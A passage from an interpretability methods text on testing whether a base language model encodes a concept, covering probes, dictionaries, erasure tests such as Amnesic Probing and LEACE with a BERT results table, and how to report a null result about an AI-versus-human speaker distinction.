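Dictionaries, probes on the activations and probes on the reconstruction error all search for directions in the layers the researcher chose, so they could all miss a concept that is encoded nonlinearly. Prompting and light fine-tuning don't depend on the layer or the form of the encoding, but they can fail when the model has the concept and doesn't express it.

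Base models often know more than they write. Before any instruction training, TypewriterLM recalled 0.9% of the events before its cut-off. After training on 1,030 instruction examples, it recalled 3.6%. By a looser standard, recall rose from 6.1% to 20.5%. The examples were too few to teach it most of those facts, so the base model must already have contained them. A base model that doesn't mention being an AI when asked may likewise know more than it writes.

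The controls also show how much each method adds, which the earlier comparisons of dictionaries could not. Suppose one dictionary misses 12 of 100 controls. If a second dictionary finds 3 of those 12 and a probe finds 9, their detection rates for concepts that the first dictionary misses are 25% and 75%. If a researcher counts a control as found when any method finds it, the 3/n bound applies to the methods as a set, and she doesn't need to assume that they fail independently.

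Using more methods also produces more false finds. Five independent methods with a false-find rate of 5% each have a combined rate of 23%. The higher rate weakens a null result only slightly. With a detection rate of 0.9, the probability that the concept is present falls to 0.23 instead of 0.20. The higher rate weakens a positive result much more, because that result now multiplies the odds by only 4 instead of 18. If a single method reports the concept, the researcher should repeat that search on new texts before accepting the result.

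### Erasure tests

Sometimes a probe does find the concept, and the researcher wants to claim only that the base model makes no use of it. She can then remove the information and see whether the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an older language model. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction w that it had found from every activation:

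h′ = h − (w · h)w

where w has length 1. They repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, and then let BERT predict words from the altered activations.

Removing information about detailed parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% to 12%. Removing an equal number of random directions lowered it only to 56%, so much of the loss came from the property itself. Removing information about where phrases end left accuracy at 94%, even though a probe had used that information to classify 83% of words correctly, compared with 59% for guessing. BERT apparently did not use that information at the layer tested.

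If a probe does no better than chance, it follows only that the model isn't using the information in ways as simple as the probe. Elazar and colleagues go further and write that the model cannot be using the information. But any later layers can multiply two directions together, which the linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT couldn't do.

If erasing a concept from a model's activations doesn't change its behavior, the result is ambiguous. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tested five image models on 18 made-up classes of figure, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a type of outline. After they erased the layout, probes could mostly no longer detect it, but a classifier on the same altered activations still distinguished figures by layout far more often than chance. The classifier may have relied on a separate code for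 each whole class instead of the layout itself, or the erasure may have left part of the layout behind, since they had removed only the most prominent direction. When they removed more, accuracy also fell for the properties they had meant to keep. They conclude that they cannot tell whether the representation is flawed or the erasure failed.

Better erasure methods have since removed part of this ambiguity. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations to erase the grammatical relations between words. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that removes, in one step, everything a linear probe could use, and it changes the activations much less. Mean projection, a simpler method, removes the direction between the average activation of one class and that of the rest. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka,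 Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared the three methods on BERT. The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1 before any erasure.

| Method | Grammatical relations erased | As many random directions | Parts of speech erased | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7 | 4.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Class averages | 79.5 | 94.0 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
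| LEACE | 86.8 | 93.7 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

In this replication, erasing the properties with the original method harmed BERT's performance less than erasing random directions, so the results don't show whether BERT uses these properties. With the newer methods, erasing the properties clearly harmed performance, while erasing random directions had little effect. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back, its accuracy returned to about 97%, which confirms that the erasure had removed little else.

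Suppose a researcher uses LEACE to erase the distinction between AI and human speakers at one layer, and the base model's predictions don't change. She can rule out a remaining linear trace at that layer, but the model could still encode the distinction nonlinearly there, or a later layer could recompute it from other tokens. She should therefore erase other distinctions as controls. If erasing the distinction between witness and lawyer changes how the model continues a cross-examination, but erasing the one between AI and human doesn't change how it continues a chatbot transcript, she has fairly good evidence that the model doesn't use the AI-human distinction.

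### Reporting a null result

If the search misses many of its controls, the researcher should call the result inconclusive, as Hai and Li advise for underpowered probes. If it finds them, she can claim absence for concepts as easy to find as those controls, within the layers and texts that she searched. She should publish the list of controls, so that a reader who thinks them too easy can substitute a lower detection rate. For the AI chatbot, her report might read:

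> We found no direction in layers 10 to 20 of this base model that distinguishes an AI speaker from a human one in plain-text dialogue. Linear probes, three dictionaries and probes on the dictionaries' reconstruction errors together found all 30 control concepts of similar frequency and abstractness, so we probably miss fewer than 10% of such concepts. We did not test for nonlinear codes or use the chat template.
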